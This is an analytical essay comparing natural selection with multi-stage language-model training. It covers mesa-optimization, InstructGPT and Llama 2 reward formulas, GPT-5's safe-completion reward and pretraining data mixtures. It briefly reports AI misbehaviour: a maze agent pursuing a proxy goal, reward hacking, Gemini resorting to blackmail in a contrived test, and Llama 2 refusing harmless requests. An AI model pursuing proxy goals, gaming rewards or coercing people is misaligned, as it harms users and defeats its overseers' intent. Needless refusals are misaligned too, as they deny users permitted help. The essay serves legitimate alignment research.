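# Whether machine learning training objectives are any more unitary than natural selection's

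## The argument from evolution and five tests for a single objective

In machine learning, developers train an AI model by running a program that repeatedly adjusts it to score better on an objective they chose. Natural selection also builds complicated things through many small changes, and some researchers who worry about advanced AI treat it as the best precedent for what training might produce. They argue that selection optimized humans for one thing, the spread of their genes, but humans ended up wanting other things, and that an AI may likewise end up wanting something other than what its training rewarded.

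Critics reply that natural selection never had a single objective. The same question applies to machine learning. A textbook image classifier has one objective, but a commercial chatbot goes through several kinds of training with different scores, and some of those scores change during training. It is therefore less obvious than the phrase "the training objective" suggests that such a model has a single objective, or that it comes any closer to having one than humans did under natural selection.

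### How training works

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Text goes in, and out comes a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Billions of adjustable numbers, the parameters, determine those probabilities, and nobody sets them by hand. Developers choose a loss, a number that measures how badly the model did on an example, and a procedure called gradient descent brings it down. For each parameter, the procedure works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. Then it moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

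$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ for the slopes and $\eta$ for the size of the step. After a great many such steps on fresh examples, the model is good at whatever the loss measures. The loss depends on outputs alone. If two different inner mechanisms would give the same outputs on every training example, they have the same loss, and nothing in the loss favours one over the other.

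A chatbot usually gets three kinds of training. In pretraining, which comes first and uses the most text, the model predicts the next token in existing documents. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 0.7 if the model gave that token a 50% chance and about 4.6 if it gave it a 1% chance. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss but replaces the documents with a much smaller set of example answers, often written by people the developers hire.

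In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answer or takes a series of actions, instead of copying a supplied answer, and a scoring rule returns a number called the reward. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more probable. The reward can come from a mechanical check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests, or from a reward model, which is a second model fitted to human or AI judgments about which answers are better. Researchers call the model being trained a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Training aims to increase the expected return, which is the total reward the policy would collect on average. Maximizing the expected return is equivalent to minimizing a loss equal to its negative.

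A process can reward one thing and produce a system that pursues another, so the two need separate names. The outer objective is what a training or selection process rewards. The learned goal is whatever the trained system steers towards, as far as its behaviour across many situations reveals it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) drew a closely related distinction in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a network a mesa-optimizer if it searches through possible plans for ones that score well on some inner criterion. They call that criterion the mesa-objective, and the objective that the programmers specify the "base objective". "Learned goal" is a broader term, because it applies whether or not the network runs such a search.

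Their toy example shows how the two can differ. An agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. On those mazes, a reward for reaching anything red would be identical, so an agent that steers towards red things scores exactly as well as one that steers towards doors. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate competently to a red object instead of a door.

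### The argument

Hubinger and colleagues also illustrate the distinction with biology. They write that, to a first approximation, evolution selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, which is an organism's effect on the spread of its genes through its own offspring and its relatives. Human brains pursue goals, but the frequency of one's genes in the population is generally not among them. They cite the decision not to have children as one consequence. In a footnote, they say they do not expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny, and they offer it as an illustration and, to some extent, an existence proof.

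Other writers rely on it much more heavily. *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, presents humans as the only known case of an outer optimization process producing a general intelligence. He says that optimization on even a "very exact, very simple loss function" failed to produce minds that pursued it, although the ancestral environment had optimized humans for "this one thing and nothing else". He adds that farming did not break the link between human behaviour and fitness, which broke late and fast, with a burst of technology that included contraception.

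Nate Soares, also of MIRI, made the same comparison central that year in *A central AI alignment problem*. The post describes apes that ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and that could not have reasoned about genes. Their human descendants can, but understanding the connection did not make them eat and mate for the sake of their genes. Instead, they invented condoms. Soares likewise expects an AI's skills to carry over to new situations without the aims it was intended to have. In a later post, *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares imagines someone offering to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a calculating module that serves your fitness better, an offer that a real fitness maximizer would accept.

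Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Natural selection optimized the ancestors of humans for a single objective, inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Humans do not pursue inclusive genetic fitness, and readily trade it away for other things.
3. Training resembles natural selection in the respect that matters: both adjust the insides of a system according to its outward results, and neither can write a goal into it directly.
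4. So developers who train an AI on an objective should not expect the AI to pursue that objective, least of all in situations unlike its training.

Few people dispute the claim about what humans want. The resemblance between the two processes has some mathematical basis. Frank, an evolutionary biologist at the University of California, Irvine, writes natural selection and gradient descent as cases of one equation, in which change equals the slope of performance, rescaled, plus a bias and some noise. But that equation describes a single step and does not specify whether the next step improves the same measure of performance.

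The premise about "a single objective" is doubtful, and even its advocates hedge on it. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, speaks of the "single, unified objective" for which our ancestors were "trained". One of its footnotes grants that natural selection is "not a particularly simple or unified process". *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* concedes that evolution is too incoherent to count as wanting any one thing, but argues that this doesn't improve matters, since an AI might see its makers' muddled wishes the same way.

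In 2023 the writer Kaj Sotala denied the premise, arguing that selection favours whichever traits are advantageous at the time and that inclusive genetic fitness only measures how strongly it favours them. Sotala contrasted this with AI training, where people who want a model to classify pictures reward correct classification from beginning to end. If the evolutionary comparison holds, a system trained in that way should be more likely than humans were to do what its training selected for. The contrast depends on a checkable claim about how people train AI systems. That claim is true of a picture classifier, but it needs an argument for the large models that laboratories now release.

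### Five tests

A process may have a single objective in one sense of "single" but not in another. An outer objective is unitary in the full sense required by the premise about evolution if the answer to all five of these questions is yes.

1. Is there one number? The process has to rank candidates on one scale. A count of surviving offspring does this for two moths. An average error does it for two versions of a classifier, whereas separate marks for helpfulness and harmlessness, with no rate of exchange between them, do not.
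2. Is the number about one content? A single figure can add up unlike things. A farmer who breeds cows on an index of milk yield and temperament uses one number with two contents, and so does a developer whose reward is half correctness and half politeness.
3. Is it fixed over time? A thick coat is an advantage in an ice age and a burden after it. A classifier's labels normally stay the same from the first step of training to the last, but a developer can replace them halfway.
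4. Is it independent of the learner? The same behaviour should earn the same score whatever the learner and its rivals currently do. Height wins a plant sunlight only if its neighbours are shorter. The correct label of a photograph does not depend on the model's guess, but the value of a chess opening depends on the opponent, who in some kinds of training is a copy of the player.
5. Is there one selecting process? Genes in the same body can spread by different routes, so that what helps one harms another. In training, gradient descent adjusts the parameters while people decide which versions of the model to keep.

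Any objective looks unitary if it is described generally enough, so the tests have to be applied to selection and training at the same level of description. If "leave more copies of your genes" counts as one fixed objective through every change of climate, then "please the grader" counts as one through every change of grader. Anyone who holds that a new grader makes a new objective has to accept that a new climate does too. Much of the disagreement about evolution seems to come from describing one process generally and the other specifically.

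### Natural selection under the tests

Biologists do have a number. Suppose a light-coloured moth has 300 offspring and 1% of them survive to breed. Its fitness is 3. If dark colouring raises survival to 1.33%, the fitness of a dark moth is 4, and a population that starts half light and half dark will be about 88% dark after seven generations. But only the comparison matters. A gene variant with a fitness of 3 spreads against a rival with 2 and dwindles against a rival with 4. The Price equation, an identity that tracks how the frequency of a gene changes over a generation, makes this explicit in the form that Grafen (2008), in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, derives:

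$$\Delta p = \mathrm{Cov}\!\left(p_i, \frac{w_i}{\bar w}\right) + \mathrm{E}\!\left[\frac{w_i}{\bar w}\,\Delta p_i\right]$$

Here $p_i$ is the frequency of the gene within individual $i$, $w_i$ is that individual's reproductive success and $\bar w$ is the average reproductive success in the population. The last term covers distortions between parent and gamete (a sperm or egg cell) and is often negligible. Reproductive success enters the equation only as a ratio to the average.

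Lehmann and Rousset (2014), in *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization*, point out that the average fitness of a population of constant size is exactly one in every generation, however much selection has occurred. Parents with more offspring than average pass on their genes but not their full advantage, because their offspring compete against a population that has changed in the same direction. Selection therefore has no counterpart to the falling loss curve of a training run.

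Selection does rather well on content. Inclusive fitness adds to an organism's own offspring its effects on relatives, who are likely to carry the same genes. Its best-known expression, Hamilton's rule, holds that helping others at a reproductive cost evolves when $rb > c$, where $c$ is the cost to the helper, $b$ the benefit to the recipient and $r$ their relatedness. Help to a full sibling, with $r = \tfrac{1}{2}$, must bring the sibling more than twice what the helper loses. Inclusive fitness counts only copies of genes, which is the proponents' best support for saying that selection has a single objective. But this scoring rule doesn't exist as a separate item in nature, whereas a loss function is stored in a file and a computer evaluates it. Organisms survive and breed, or fail to, for thousands of unrelated reasons, and biologists compute fitness from the outcome.

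The traits that increase fitness change with the environment. Peppered moths in England were mostly light, which hid them from birds on clean bark. Industrial soot gave the advantage to dark moths, and cleaner air later gave it back to light ones, so selection on colour reversed twice. Such reversals matter for general claims about optimality because selection on a trait must stay the same throughout the slow genetic changes that would perfect it, and nothing guarantees that it will. *Fitness maximization*, Birch's philosophical survey of those claims, cites the biologists Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman for this condition.

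An organism's surroundings also include the other members of its species. If a few fruiting bushes evolve trunks, they overshadow their neighbours and take their light and water, so trunks spread. Once every plant has a trunk, they all shade one another, must grow wood, and bear less fruit than the bushes did. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, because the advantage of a trait depends on how common it and its rivals are. In some cases it makes populations cycle. Birch also reports a 1967 result by Sacks in which it brings a population to a stable equilibrium at a fitness minimum. It is hard to describe a learner that settles at the worst point in its neighbourhood as optimizing a fixed score.

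The genes in a body also don't all gain from the same outcomes. Grafen notes that the Price equation holds for any set of genes that share a pattern of inheritance. Where the patterns differ, biologists speak of intragenomic conflict. Mitochondria, the structures that produce energy inside cells, carry a few genes of their own, which in most plants are passed on only through seeds, not pollen. A mitochondrial gene that stops a plant from making pollen can therefore spread if the plant then produces slightly more seeds, even though the genes in the nucleus lose one of their two routes into the next generation.

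### Grafen's result, and the doubts about it

Most biologists who study whole animals nonetheless work as though selection had a single objective. They ask which behaviour would best serve an animal's inclusive fitness, and expect to find something close to it. Grafen (2006), in the *Journal of Theoretical Biology*, gave the first fully explicit justification for this approach, arguing that selection tends to produce organisms that act as if they were maximizing their inclusive fitness.

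Grafen's 2008 introduction shows how the reasoning works in the simplest case, where individuals do not affect one another. It connects the Price equation to an optimization problem, which is to find the phenotype $\varphi$ (a body plan or a way of behaving) that maximizes some function $f(\varphi)$ within a set $\Phi$ of feasible options. The connection relies on two definitions. A population has "no scope for selection" if no gene is expected to change in frequency. It has "no potential for selection" if switching any one individual's phenotype to any alternative in $\Phi$ would never make a gene unique to that individual spread. Both conditions hold exactly when every individual has the best phenotype in $\Phi$, with $f$ as the number of successful gametes. The 2006 paper extends the scheme to social behaviour, with inclusive fitness as the quantity maximized, and allows almost any genetic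 architecture and any amount of uncertainty.

The framework does not allow fitness to depend on frequency, so it excludes the trunk, the bush and every other case in which the score changes with the population. According to Birch, it also assumes no mutation, no selection among gametes, fair division of genes between gametes, and one mode of inheritance for all the relevant genes. These simplifications are reasonable for a theorem, but several of them exclude features that make selection's objective less than unitary, so the result is not evidence that those features are unimportant.

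Population geneticists had doubts long before. The oldest concern average fitness, which textbooks picture as a landscape that selection climbs. Average fitness does rise reliably in models with one gene, random mating and constant fitness values. In 1964 the statistician P. A. P. Moran built a two-gene model in which it falls under selection alone, because reproduction breaks up combinations of genes that had done well together. Social behaviour can lower the average in a simpler way. In the model Lehmann and Rousset analyse, a mutant that raises its bearer's fecundity by 1 unit and reduces its neighbours' by 3, at a relatedness of 0.1, has a net advantage of $1 - 0.1 \times 3 = 0.7$ and spreads. Its effect on the population is $1 - 3 = -2$, so average fecundity falls as the mutant spreads.

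R. A. Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection", from 1930, is correct but does not rule this out. It equates a rate of increase in fitness with a variance, which cannot be negative, but that rate covers only the part of the change that would occur if each gene's average effect stayed the same. Birch describes selection as pushing a population uphill on a fitness landscape while also reshaping that landscape.

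Grafen has a good answer to the doubts about averages. A biologist who calls an eye well designed is talking about the options open to an individual, so a decline in the population's average fitness doesn't refute the claim. But the claim about individuals has problems too. One gene variant protects people against malaria if they carry a single copy and gives them sickle-cell anaemia if they carry two. Where malaria is common, selection holds the variant at a low, steady frequency, yet many people lack the best available phenotype because they have either anaemia or no protection. Under Grafen's definitions, this population is not at a resting point, because selection still favours resistance. But a population in which everyone carries exactly one copy does count as a resting point, even though selection would start to act on the very next generation. Grafen has acknowledged "an element of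 evasion" in this.

Inclusive fitness also requires reproductive success to be a sum of separate contributions, each traceable to one actor, as *The inclusive fitness controversy* explains. Without that condition, it makes no sense to credit the larvae in an ant nest to the workers that rear them instead of the queen that laid the eggs, as inclusive fitness does. Lehmann and Rousset regard cases that meet the condition as the exception in social life. In other cases, one can still construct a function that individuals behave as if they maximize, but it no longer corresponds to fecundity, fitness or anything else with a plain biological meaning.

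Defenders of inclusive fitness concede much of this. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, do not dispute that other quantities, such as plain offspring number, predict genetic change accurately in a wider range of models. They defend inclusive fitness as a practical framework without which the study of social behaviour would be more or less impossible. Their position is much closer to the "first approximation" of Hubinger and colleagues than to Yudkowsky's "one thing and nothing else".

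Their later paper, *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness*, favours a definition of maximization that takes rivals into account from the start. The incumbent strategy, which everyone else already follows, is stable if no rare mutant would spread better against it than the incumbent itself does. Organisms at such a point are maximizing something, but the fitness function now has two inputs, the mutant's strategy and the incumbent's. The definition therefore keeps the maximum by giving up independence from the learner.

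## InstructGPT and Llama 2: several losses added into one number

Sotala's contrast between evolution and AI training relied on a picture classifier, whose loss has one term that stays the same throughout training. Chatbot developers gave up that arrangement early. In 2022 OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to maximize a sum of three terms. In 2023 Meta trained Llama 2 using two reward models and a rule for switching between them. Both models are long obsolete, but their developers published the formulas and their weights, and newer recipes still combine signals in similar ways.

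### The three terms of InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning. They then ranked sets of four to nine outputs for the same prompt, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the policy to maximize

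$$\mathrm{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathrm{E}\left[\log \pi(z)\right]$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the policy's answer, $r$ the reward model's score and $z$ a passage of pretraining text. The policy is $\pi$, and $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of it from the start of this stage. The team set $\beta$ to 0.02 and $\gamma$ to 27.8.

The score $r$ stands for the contractors' preferences, which already combined several criteria, since ranking two answers meant weighing helpfulness, truthfulness and harm against each other. During training, the team told contractors to prioritize helpfulness. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what it really cared about. So the team knew that the reward differed from the standard it used to judge the result. Contractors also agreed with each other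 only about 73% of the time.

The second term penalizes the policy for drifting from its starting point. Suppose training makes every token of a 50-token answer 1.5 times as probable as before. The logarithm of the ratio is then 50 × ln 1.5, or about 20, and with $\beta$ at 0.02 the penalty is 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 points of reward. This protects against over-optimization. A reward model is only reliable on answers like those it was fitted to, and a policy that moves far enough away can find answers that score well but that people dislike. Human raters gave poor marks to models trained with no penalty and to models trained with $\beta$ at 2. The best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

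The third term is the ordinary pretraining loss with its sign reversed. The team added it because early runs had made the model worse at standard language tests. These are scores for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, when the prompt included a few worked examples:

| Test | GPT-3 | Reward and drift charge only | All three terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage (F1) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
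| DROP, reasoning about a passage (F1) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative answers (%) | 25.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

A heavier drift penalty could not replace the pretraining term. When Ouyang and colleagues raised $\beta$ a hundredfold in a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the reward fell sharply and the test scores still did not recover. The likely reason, judging from the formula, is that the drift penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts, whereas the pretraining term covers text of every kind. But the pretraining term also cancelled most of the gain in truthfulness in the smallest model, as the last row of the table shows. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 19% in GPT-3 to 52% without the term, but only to 29% with it.

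The weights 0.02 and 27.8 multiply quantities on different scales, so they don't measure importance. The team found workable values by trial and didn't derive 27.8 from a view about how much French translation is worth. In its sweep on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, any $\gamma$ of 20 or more restored performance on the tests but somewhat reduced the reward.

### What a weighted sum can and cannot do

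Scalarization means turning several objectives into one number, usually by a weighted sum. Take a model with a single parameter $\theta$ and two losses, $\theta^2$ and $(\theta-1)^2$. The first is lowest at 0 and the second at 1. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the total is

$$0.7\,\theta^2 + 0.3\,(\theta-1)^2$$

and its slope is $2\theta - 0.6$, which is zero at $\theta = 0.3$. There the two losses are 0.09 and 0.49. Everywhere between 0 and 1 the separate slopes have opposite signs, a tiny case of the gradient conflict that comes up when developers train on many tasks, but the total has one minimum and gradient descent heads for it as it would for any other. In that sense the sum is a perfectly good single objective. Still, 0.3 is the best value for neither loss, and equal weights would have moved it to 0.5.

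Maximizing a weighted sum can rule out a reasonable compromise, whatever the weights. Suppose three policies score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) for helpfulness and safety, where higher is better. With a weight of $w$ on helpfulness and $1-w$ on safety, their totals are $w$, $1-w$ and 0.4. Either $w$ or $1-w$ is at least 0.5, so the third policy never wins. Yet no policy matches or beats another on both objectives, so all three are on the Pareto front, the set of options for which no available alternative is at least as good on every objective and better on one.

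This depends on which other policies are available. A model that chose between the first two by coin toss would average (0.5, 0.5), which beats the third on both objectives. That average is misleading for a chatbot, though, because every answer would be either dangerous or useless.

Developers who want the third policy can multiply the scores instead, as OpenAI did for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give each answer a helpfulness score $h$ and a safety score $s$, both between 0 and 1, and set the reward to $h \cdot s$. The policies at (1, 0) and (0, 1) then get a reward of 0. The coin toss also gets 0, because they multiply the two scores separately for each answer. The policy at (0.4, 0.4) gets 0.16.

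OpenAI had a practical reason for the new training method. Its earlier model o3, trained either to comply fully or to refuse, fully answered a technical question about setting off pyrotechnics but refused the same question in more suspicious wording. GPT-5 answered the innocent-sounding version with general guidance and withheld the operational figures. In a controlled comparison that changed only the safety training, the new method made answers to such dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on plainly benign or malicious ones.

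### Llama 2's switch

Meta had moved away from the plain weighted sum two years earlier. *Llama 2* (2023) trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because the two can conflict and a single model might struggle to judge both. In tests on Meta's own data, the safety model picked the answer people preferred in 64.5% of safety comparisons, barely ahead of the helpfulness model's 62.8%. The helpfulness model had a larger lead on helpfulness comparisons, with 63.2% against the safety model's 56.2%.

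Llama 2's training used an answer's safety score as the reward if the prompt was tagged as likely to draw an unsafe answer, or if that score was below 0.15. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score. It then rescaled the result and subtracted a penalty for drift like InstructGPT's.

If an answer to an untagged prompt has a helpfulness score of 0.9, its reward before rescaling is 0.9 when its safety score is 0.16, but 0.14 when its safety score is 0.14. On untagged prompts, additional safety above the threshold doesn't change the reward, and on tagged prompts, additional helpfulness doesn't change it. Every answer gets one number, but safety doesn't trade for helpfulness at a constant rate. Of the three policies above, the rule gives the highest reward to (0.4, 0.4) on untagged prompts and (0, 1) on tagged ones. The threshold also caught only 55% of the unsafe responses in Meta's safety test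 set.

The mix of training prompts also acts as a weight, though it doesn't appear in the formula. Meta kept about 0.9 million helpfulness examples fixed and raised the number of safety examples from zero to about 0.1 million. Safety scores improved a lot and the average helpfulness score stayed level. But the model more often refused harmless requests that looked dangerous. Meta's test set of such requests included one for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. On ordinary prompts, the rate of these refusals was only about 0.05%, so they barely affected the average helpfulness score.

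### Judges, rubrics and length penalties

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) documents a more recent recipe in similar detail. In its human-feedback stage, the policy writes 16 answers to each prompt. A large judge model compares each answer with the next one in a ring and scores helpfulness from 1 to 5. When the team trained on these scores alone, the policy's reasoning became longer and longer, although the judge saw only the final answers. So the team added two length terms:

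$$R_i = R_i^{\text{base}} + 0.5\,\tilde w_i^{\text{think}} + 0.5\,\tilde w_i^{\text{answer}}$$

Each $\tilde w_i$ starts as 1 for the shortest of the 16, 0 for the longest and a proportional value for the rest, and the team then subtracts the group's average. The response with the shortest reasoning gets a further 0.5 if its base score reaches the group's 80th percentile, and the response with the shortest final answer gets the same bonus on the same condition. Wordiness fell by 30% with no loss of accuracy. NVIDIA reused these length mechanisms in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026).

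These length terms fail the test of independence from the learner in a way that InstructGPT's formula does not. InstructGPT's drift penalty depends on the policy's own probabilities, but the whole expression is a fixed function of the parameters and can rank any two versions of the model. In a group of three answers under the NVIDIA scheme, an answer with 2,000 tokens of reasoning gains 0.25 if the other two take 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, and loses 0.25 if they take 1,000 and 1,500. The same text's score depends on the other answers in the group, just as the benefit of a plant's height depends on the height of its neighbours. Because the terms sum to zero in every group, their average is zero for every policy, however long its reasoning. They push each policy towards brevity but can't rank two policies. Average fitness has the same limitation in a population of constant size.

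A fixed limit avoids this problem but may hurt performance more. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) tried a penalty that began at 8,000 tokens of reasoning and removed the whole reward beyond 16,000. Accuracy on its benchmark fell from 24.6% to 20.91%. NVIDIA's chat prompts seldom needed long reasoning, which probably explains why brevity didn't hurt performance there.

For open-ended tasks, developers can use a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model checks one by one. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, the reward combines a weighted average over the criteria with smaller rewards for format, citations and searching. Each of these steps discards information. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that different patterns of verdicts can earn the same reward. If three criteria carry 3, 2 and 1 points,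 an answer that meets only the first ties with one that meets only the other two.

Using several judges makes the sum harder to justify. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with five judges in turn and found that the choice of judge alone changed the results substantially. A plain average of the judges' scores did no better than the best single judge. Their own method did better by giving confident judges more weight and excluding answers on which the judges strongly disagreed, so in effect it avoided weighing those conflicting scores against each other.

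Overrides like Llama 2's are also still in use. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes a reward for tool use based on the share $c$ of required criteria that the agent met. If the agent caused an unrequested side effect, the reward becomes $0.25c - 0.25$. An agent that met every criterion but caused such a side effect scores 0, the same as one that met none and caused no side effect. In a separate training run on following constraints, the team changed the reward formula late in training by adding a small length term.

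### One stage after another

A weighted sum describes training within a stage, but between stages training switches from one loss to another. With the earlier losses $\theta^2$ and $(\theta-1)^2$, for example, training could start at $\theta = 0.5$, use the first loss until $\theta$ is practically 0, and then switch to the second. With a step size of 0.1, each step in the second stage closes a fifth of the remaining distance to 1, so $\theta$ is 0.36 after two steps and 0.89 after ten. In the opposite order, a long second stage would end with $\theta$ near 0 instead of near 1.

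Someone could later find weights that make 0.36 the best value, but gradient descent on that weighted sum, in small steps, would have gone directly from 0.5 to 0.36 without first going down to 0. In a model with many parameters, the end point of a sequence of stages need not be the optimum of any weighted sum. The order of the stages and the time of stopping determine the balance between the losses, as weights would in a sum, but neither appears in a formula.

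The effect appeared in Llama 2. Meta trained five successive versions, retraining the reward models along the way, and the third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming lines. Meta largely fixed such problems by putting the best answers from all earlier versions back into the training data.

*NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on all tasks at once was more stable and less prone to reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) than the company's earlier staged approach, which often degraded some abilities. Yet *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) still has separate stages for a broad mixture of checkable tasks, software engineering, and human feedback, in that order. Software engineering got its own stage because its tasks take so long to run that they would have created a computing bottleneck for the others.

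The last stage of training doesn't necessarily affect a model's behavior the most. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) reports a test of this by an interpretability team. The team gave supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the production models, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The two kinds scored very similarly on unsafe answers, needless refusals, choices in alignment dilemmas and cheating at a programming task. The team warns that the finding may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini. In the discussion of the work, a reader suggested that Google's safety reinforcement learning might just be bad. Even if so, a list of the terms in the final stage's reward would be a poor guide to how these models handle harmful requests.

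A follow-up, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, traced two odd traits largely to the model that had written the fine-tuning answers. The traits were doubting that the year is really 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a highly contrived test. The team fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo, a different family of models. Both traits persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but not when the answers came from Olmo's original data. Replacing Gemini's answers on the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date removed the date trait, but deleting those prompts had almost no effect. The fine-tuning loss has no term for dates or blackmail. It rewards matching the supplied answers, which here came from a model that had already been trained on its own objectives.

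### Who sets the exchange rate

Within its reinforcement-learning stage, InstructGPT had a single number to optimize, and the formula for it stayed fixed. Training as a whole had neither a single number nor a fixed formula, because no one score covers pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together. Even within the reinforcement-learning stage, the objective was not unitary in content, since it combined contractors' preferences with the prediction of web text. Selection was also split between gradient descent, which did the adjusting, and people, who chose $\beta$ and $\gamma$ after looking at ratings and test scores that were not in the formula.

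Natural selection also combines unlike quantities. A moth's fitness, for instance, is its fecundity multiplied by its offspring's survival rate. GPT-5's reward has the same form, and in both cases the trade-off between the factors depends on their current values. An extra percentage point of survival gives a moth with 300 young three more surviving offspring, but gives a moth with 100 young only one more.

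OpenAI could have used $h \cdot s^2$ to make safety count for more, and the reward would have been equally valid. The moth's formula can't be changed this way, because fecundity times the square of survival is not the number of surviving offspring. That number determines how survival and fecundity trade off. Developers have to choose the tradeoff between helpfulness and safety themselves, because the two don't contribute to a single count. In content, then, selection comes closer to a single objective than these training recipes do.

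## Pretraining data mixtures: what next-token prediction leaves open

Pretraining looks like the best candidate for a single objective in a chatbot's training. It uses one loss throughout, the error in predicting the next token, with no separate terms for helpfulness, safety or length. This kind of training also uses most of the computing power, over 90% for Olmo 3, a family of language models that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025.

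The formula for next-token prediction doesn't specify which text the model should predict. Developers choose the text and how much of it comes from web pages, code or academic papers. Those proportions are weights in the objective, much as $\gamma$ was in InstructGPT's.

### What Olmo 3 learned to predict

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the training text, the code and the intermediate versions of the model, so outsiders can see exactly what went into the loss. The team trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters in three phases. The first phase draws on a mix of 5.93 trillion tokens. The next, called midtraining, adds 100 billion tokens from a very different mix:

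| Kind of text | First phase | Midtraining |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 76.1% | 27.5% |
| Academic PDFs | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Code | 6.9% | 20.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.4% | 19.2% |
| Encyclopedias and textbooks | 0.04% | none |
| Questions with answers | none | 13.9% |
| Worked reasoning | none | 8.3% |
| Instructions with responses | none | 6.1% |

The last phase teaches the model to handle long documents. About 66% of its text comes from the midtraining mix, 18% is long academic PDFs, and 16% is long PDFs to which the team added exercises, such as counting how often a word occurs.

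Even the first phase doesn't follow the proportions of the available text. Web pages made up 87% of the team's pool but only 76% of the mix. The pool held 137 billion tokens of code and the mix has 409 billion, so the average piece of code appears about three times. Within each web topic, the team dropped the lowest-quality pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. They rated quality with a small classifier whose examples of good text included chatbot conversations and answers from a forum for simple explanations, so the first phase already favours text that resembles what an assistant should write.

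Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 groups the model's training text by content rather than origin: roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. These categories don't match Olmo 3's closely enough to compare each one, but Meta clearly gave code a larger share than Olmo 3's first phase did. Ettinger and colleagues note that Llama 3.1 had its long-document phase before midtraining and used 800 billion tokens for it. Olmo 3 had this phase after midtraining, with 50 billion tokens for the smaller model and 100 billion for the larger.

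Midtraining accounts for less than 2% of Olmo 3's tokens, but in the 7-billion-parameter model it raised the average mathematics score from 23.5 to 59.8 and the code score from 19.8 to 31.9. The long-document phase then lowered them to 54.4 and 30.6. The team had expected some decline. In early experiments, a mix with 66% long documents lowered scores on a set of ordinary tests by 2.5 points, and a mix with 34% lowered them by only 0.8, which is why most of the final phase repeats shorter text.

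The objective "predict the next token" stayed the same across training phases. But if we describe objectives at a level where a new climate gives a moth a new one, then a new data mixture also gives a language model a new one.

### When the weights matter

*Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) writes the pretraining objective as a weighted sum over sources:

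$$L(\theta) = \sum_{k} w_k\,\mathrm{E}_{x \sim D_k}\left[\ell_\theta(x)\right]$$

where $D_k$ is a source, $w_k$ its share of the training text and $\ell_\theta(x)$ the model's loss on a passage $x$. No one has to multiply anything by $w_k$. If 7% of the passages are code, code contributes 7% of the average loss.

These weights sometimes do not matter. Suppose the context always reveals the source, as a few lines of Python do, and the model has unlimited capacity and training. The model can then improve its predictions for Python without changing its predictions for recipes. Every term in the sum can therefore reach its own minimum, and any positive weights lead to the same predictions. In the earlier example, by contrast, the losses $\theta^2$ and $(\theta-1)^2$ could not both reach their minimum because they shared a single parameter.

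It still has to compromise if the context doesn't reveal the source. Say that two sources have weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and that after some ambiguous phrase a certain token follows with probability 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second. The best prediction is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

which is right for neither source. Reversing the weights would make it 0.30. No amount of capacity helps, because the information isn't in the text.

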